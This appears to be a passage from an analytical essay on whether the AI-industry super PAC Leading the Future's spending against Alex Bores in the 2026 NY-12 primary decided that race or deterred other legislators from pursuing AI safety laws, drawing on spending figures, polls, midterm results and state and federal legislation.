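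Schwalbe received 7,819 votes, more than Lasher's margin over Bores. If she had not been on the ballot and all her supporters had voted for Lasher or Bores, Bores would have needed about 78 percent of them to win. He might have won a majority of voters who wanted a candidate to Lasher's left, but nothing in the published polls suggests that his lead among them was that large. Some of Schwalbe's supporters would also have chosen another candidate or stayed at home.

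The same calculation for Schlossberg gives a lower threshold, about 68 percent, because he had more votes to redistribute. In a race this close, a modest change in any of several groups could have reversed the result, so a factor large enough to matter was not necessarily the cause.

### Two ways to imagine the race without LTF

Bores lost by 4 points. Whether LTF defeated him depends on what else would have been different if it had stayed out, including whether the advertisements supporting him would still have run. Suppose, for illustration, that the attacks reduced his margin by 5 points and the supporting advertisements improved it by 6. Without the attacks, he would have won by 1 point if the supporting advertisements had still run, but lost by 5 if they had not.

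If LTF had spent nothing and Bores's supporters had still spent $16 million, he would have won by 1 point, so one could say that the attacks beat him. If neither side had spent anything, he would have lost by 5 points, so it would also be true that LTF's decision to enter the race, together with the response it provoked, left him slightly better off.

The second comparison is probably closer to what would have happened, because much of the support was a response to LTF. It is not exact, because some donors who worried about AI safety would surely have helped Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, even if LTF had not opposed him, and Bloomberg might have given Lasher less if Bores had looked weaker.

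The sizes of the two effects are unknown and probably cannot be measured from the published record. The attacks, the favorable advertisements and the outside support for Lasher reached the same voters in the same weeks. The groups could also adjust their spending as the race changed, which would distort a simple comparison of spending with Bores's standing. If LTF spent more in June because he was gaining, its attacks would appear to have helped him. Public First's support would likewise appear to have hurt him if the group spent more because he was in trouble.

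Researchers cannot estimate the effect of the advertising by comparing media markets within NY-12 either, because the whole district is in one county and one media market. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) estimated advertising's effects partly by comparing neighboring counties in different media markets, where similar people had seen different amounts of it. It found larger effects in contests for lower offices than in presidential ones.

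The last published poll finished on 1 June, before the two AI networks spent most of their money. Later polls might have helped show what the spending changed. LTF and Public First may have private polls from the final weeks that would show how the race moved.

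## Whether the campaign deterred other politicians

LTF's advertisements could have served as a warning to other politicians even if they did not decide the race. A politician who feared the same treatment might write a weaker AI safety bill or none at all, or avoid the subject while running for office.

Bores made opposing claims about whether the campaign would deter other politicians. A week before the primary, Brown and colleagues reported that he had warned the spending would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress from trying to rein in the industry. On the night he lost, he said that "the example set here was not the one the AI oligarchs intended", according to a public radio story carried by WYSU (2026). Each claim was useful to him when he made it, so neither is good evidence.

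Bill counts since June are also weak evidence of deterrence, because most state legislatures finish their regular sessions by then. LTF's spending after the primary and the way politicians talked about AI are easier to observe.

### LTF's spending after the primary

By 26 October, LTF had spent $27.38 million on primaries and $7.4 million on general elections. Citation Needed puts LTF's total spending at $37.6 million by December, which means its general-election spending had reached about $10.2 million.

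| LTF's spending to December 2026 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | 50% |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | 28% |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | 22% |
| Opposing Republicans | None | 0% |

All the money in the third row was spent against Bores. LTF attacked no one else before or after June, so legislators watching for a second target saw none. LTF was therefore not retreating from a wider campaign of punishment when it chose no new target after June.

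LTF mostly spent money to support candidates rather than oppose them. Its largest effort after the primary was $5.2 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. In the remaining 48 races, it spent an average of about $500,000 supporting a candidate, roughly one-sixteenth of what it spent against Bores. It spent about $1 million each supporting two New York Democrats, Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle. Such spending could also influence legislators by giving them a reason to be friendly to the industry.

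In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. He suggested that the New York primary might be the main story of AI's role in the midterms, because it had forced the industry "to step away from the limelight". That share soon went out of date because LTF spent heavily on Graham in the last days before the election. But according to Bot Mutiny, she was the only candidate in a competitive general election whom LTF had supported by then.

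LTF may have stopped at one target because it thought it had made its point, or because it had learned how unpopular AI was. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a nonprofit that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". LTF has not confirmed either explanation.

Public hostility is the better supported of the two. A poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio found that about three-quarters would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC was helping that candidate. The poll was paid for by Guardrails Alliance, which had advertised for Bores. People also often overstate how much a single fact would change their vote. But the finding fits what happened in South Carolina, where Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won.

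### The midterm results

According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Graham's defeat was the AI industry's most expensive loss in a competitive general election. Most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races also lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

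The results make LTF look less frightening, but they are weak evidence about the effect of its spending. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026), so many Republicans would have lost even if AI donors had spent nothing.

Fairshake, the crypto network on which LTF was modeled, also did poorly on election night. In 2024 it had taken credit for unseating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate, but he won. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. Most of that money came from crypto, so her count is better evidence about Fairshake than about LTF.

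In her longer analysis, White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argued that much of the crypto groups' power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, which the losses had significantly reduced. Her figures on primaries matter more for someone in Bores's position, since a Democrat in a safe seat has little to fear in November. They point in both directions:

- Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it backed winners.
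- They spent $10.3 million trying to defeat Juliana Stratton, a Democrat running for the Senate in Illinois. She won the primary and the general election, as did two House candidates whom they had attacked with more than $2 million each.

In 2024, four of the five Democrats the crypto groups opposed lost. A legislator who looked at both years would conclude that an attack in a primary is dangerous but survivable.

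LTF had just over $20 million left after the election, according to Stan. That would pay for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores. It would go much further in state legislative races, where a few hundred thousand dollars can be a lot. Legislators in other states who want to write a bill like the RAISE Act therefore still have some reason to worry.

Such a legislator also could not count on outside help. Public First, which had spent $13.2 million supporting Bores, spent nothing on general elections until late October and only $1.1 million by 26 October.

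### The data center campaign

LTF's nonprofit, Build American AI, moved to a different subject in August, when it announced a campaign in favor of data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Axios reported that the group had about $50 million in cash, more than twice what LTF had left after the election. The group planned to pay for advertising, research and public education, and to expand the campaign as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027.

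Build American AI defended data centers but accepted some conditions on them. It praised Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who was making companies pay for their own infrastructure and had paused new grid approvals until an audit was finished. The group said that making companies pay for what they used was the right balance. This concession to public anger suggests that politicians and the industry were influencing each other.

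The campaign also included a threat from Build American AI, which said its new super PAC, Building the Future, would support state and federal candidates who agreed with its agenda and oppose those who did not. The group said in August that it was focusing on issues for now, but the super PAC later helped pay for the effort to elect Graham.

Voters had not been persuaded by November. They rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Opposing a data center had become easy for politicians, but it is different from regulating how companies test their most powerful models. If LTF's attack on Bores frightened legislators away from writing safety laws, they could still have criticized data centers loudly, and the change would not have been apparent from their speeches.

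### Politicians who were not deterred

The clearest case is in New York, where Andrew Gounardes, Bores's partner on the RAISE Act, saw what happened to Bores but still introduced the stricter RAISE Act 2.0 with Jordan Wright four months later. They could have settled for the amended law, which LTF had by then endorsed. However, a sponsor who has already taken on the industry may be harder to deter than one who hasn't.

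Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won his primary for the state Senate the same day Bores lost. The White House had pressed him earlier in the year to drop a bill on AI transparency. He responded by criticizing AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his campaign, and he promised to keep working on AI, saying "the chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't" (Axios).

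Fiefia's win is good evidence that a Republican could defy Trump's staff over AI and survive. It is weaker evidence about LTF, because the pressure Axios described came from the White House. Criticizing the industry did not guarantee a win, though. In another Utah primary that day, where a proposed data center was a prominent issue, state legislator Karianne Lisonbee attacked Representative Blake Moore over his position on it and lost.

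Axios concluded that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic". Public opinion helps explain why. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in February and March 2026, 65 percent of Americans and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### A law that became weaker

Colorado is the best-known example of a state that weakened an AI law while LTF was attacking Bores. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing the state's 2024 AI Act. The new law mainly requires companies to give notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

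Colorado's legislators faced more immediate pressure than the campaign in New York, although the timing might suggest that they had learned from it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued over Colorado's law, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled. Unlike LTF, which could threaten only individual careers, the lawsuits could have overturned the law. Bores also had not lost yet, and some polls in mid-May showed him ahead.

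The federal government was pressing other states too. Trump's December 2025 executive order called for legal challenges and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If state legislators write fewer or weaker AI bills in 2027, it will be hard to separate their fear of LTF from their fear of losing that money or being sued.

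### Preemption and the new Congress

By the end of November 2026, Congress had still not passed the federal law that LTF wanted.

The administration kept trying to limit state laws without Congress. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about AI. Under it, federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted, even though Congress had never said they should. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

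In Congress, the leading proposal became friendlier to the states. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a framework that would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, set rules for businesses that use AI and decide what their own agencies buy.

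Those three areas include most of what the RAISE Act and its proposed successor cover. On 19 November, however, Trahan published a summary that called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and override only weaker state laws. New York could then keep the RAISE Act if it was stricter than the federal law, although Broadband Breakfast pointed out that someone would have to decide which state laws were "more protective".

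If Bores's defeat had frightened Congress into giving the industry what it wanted, one would expect the opposite. But Democrats had won the House between the two proposals, which is a simpler explanation than the NY-12 race. Not all of the bill's sponsors were LTF's opponents, since LTF had spent about $259,000 supporting one of them, Obernolte.

Congress passed no major AI safety law in the months after the primary, but that is not good evidence of deterrence. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (September 2026), McDaniel found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but warned that the process might be slow. According to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly have passed before the election was a weak one on electricity costs. Trump could also veto any bill passed in 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible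 Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono counted on that veto to restrain members who wanted "heavy-handed" regulation.

### Lasher and Bores since the primary

Lasher will take his seat on 3 January 2027. Fortune reported that after winning the primary, he pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation as Bores. They were also closer on data centers than their campaigns suggested, because Bores had co-sponsored a one-year moratorium in New York, which the legislature passed on 4 June.

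Lasher's pledge does not yet show that the campaign failed to deter him, because Leading the Future had not targeted him. If he leads a bill in the House that the industry dislikes, he will take the same risk that Bores took.

On 15 September, Bores and his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, launched a nonprofit called Who Decides. It had raised $10 million, more than LTF had spent against him, and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027. Gioino reported that it would work in 11 battleground states through groups already active there. Bores wanted these groups to agree on a minimum set of AI policies, much as 55 organizations had united behind the RAISE Act.

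Bores told Gioino that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary, as had 16 members of Congress in the previous week, all of them Democrats. If the numbers are right, many politicians were willing to talk to him. But he did not name them, and talking privately about AI is much less risky than writing a bill.

The members of Congress may also have called because Jacob Coxon, a researcher worried about AI safety, had resigned from Anthropic the week before. Bores said the resignation had increased the interest. Politicians who became bolder in the autumn may have been reacting to Coxon's resignation, the anger over data centers or the polls.

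### Why silent deterrence is hard to detect

Most voters want more regulation, so a politician who defies the industry has good reason to announce it. Legislators who drop a bill because they fear a super PAC have strong reason to hide it, since admitting it would make them look weak. The public record will therefore include more politicians like Fiefia than politicians who gave in, whatever the true numbers are.

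Counting AI safety bills would not show whether the campaign deterred legislators, because other factors also affect the number. Suppose 100 state legislators were planning to write one each for 2027. LTF's campaign frightens 15 of them into giving up, while growing public concern persuades 40 others to write one. The number of bills would rise from 100 to 125 even though the campaign had deterred 15 legislators.

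Weaker bills are just as hard to interpret. Bores dropped a requirement for outside audits from the RAISE Act while revising it, long before LTF existed. Another sponsor might remove the same requirement next year because of LTF, on the advice of engineers or to win one more vote, and the published text would look the same in each case.

The campaign could deter politicians even when the public supports regulation. Gioino compared AI regulation with gun control, where background checks have had close to 90 percent support in both parties, yet Congress rarely acts. People usually blame that inaction on lobbying by a determined minority.

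Researchers could compare bills introduced before and after the campaign in the four states LTF first chose with those in other states. This would be an imperfect test, because legislators in those four states were already trying to restrain AI. Researchers might learn more from confidential interviews with legislators and their staff, especially if they asked about bills and clauses that the legislators' offices had drafted but never introduced.
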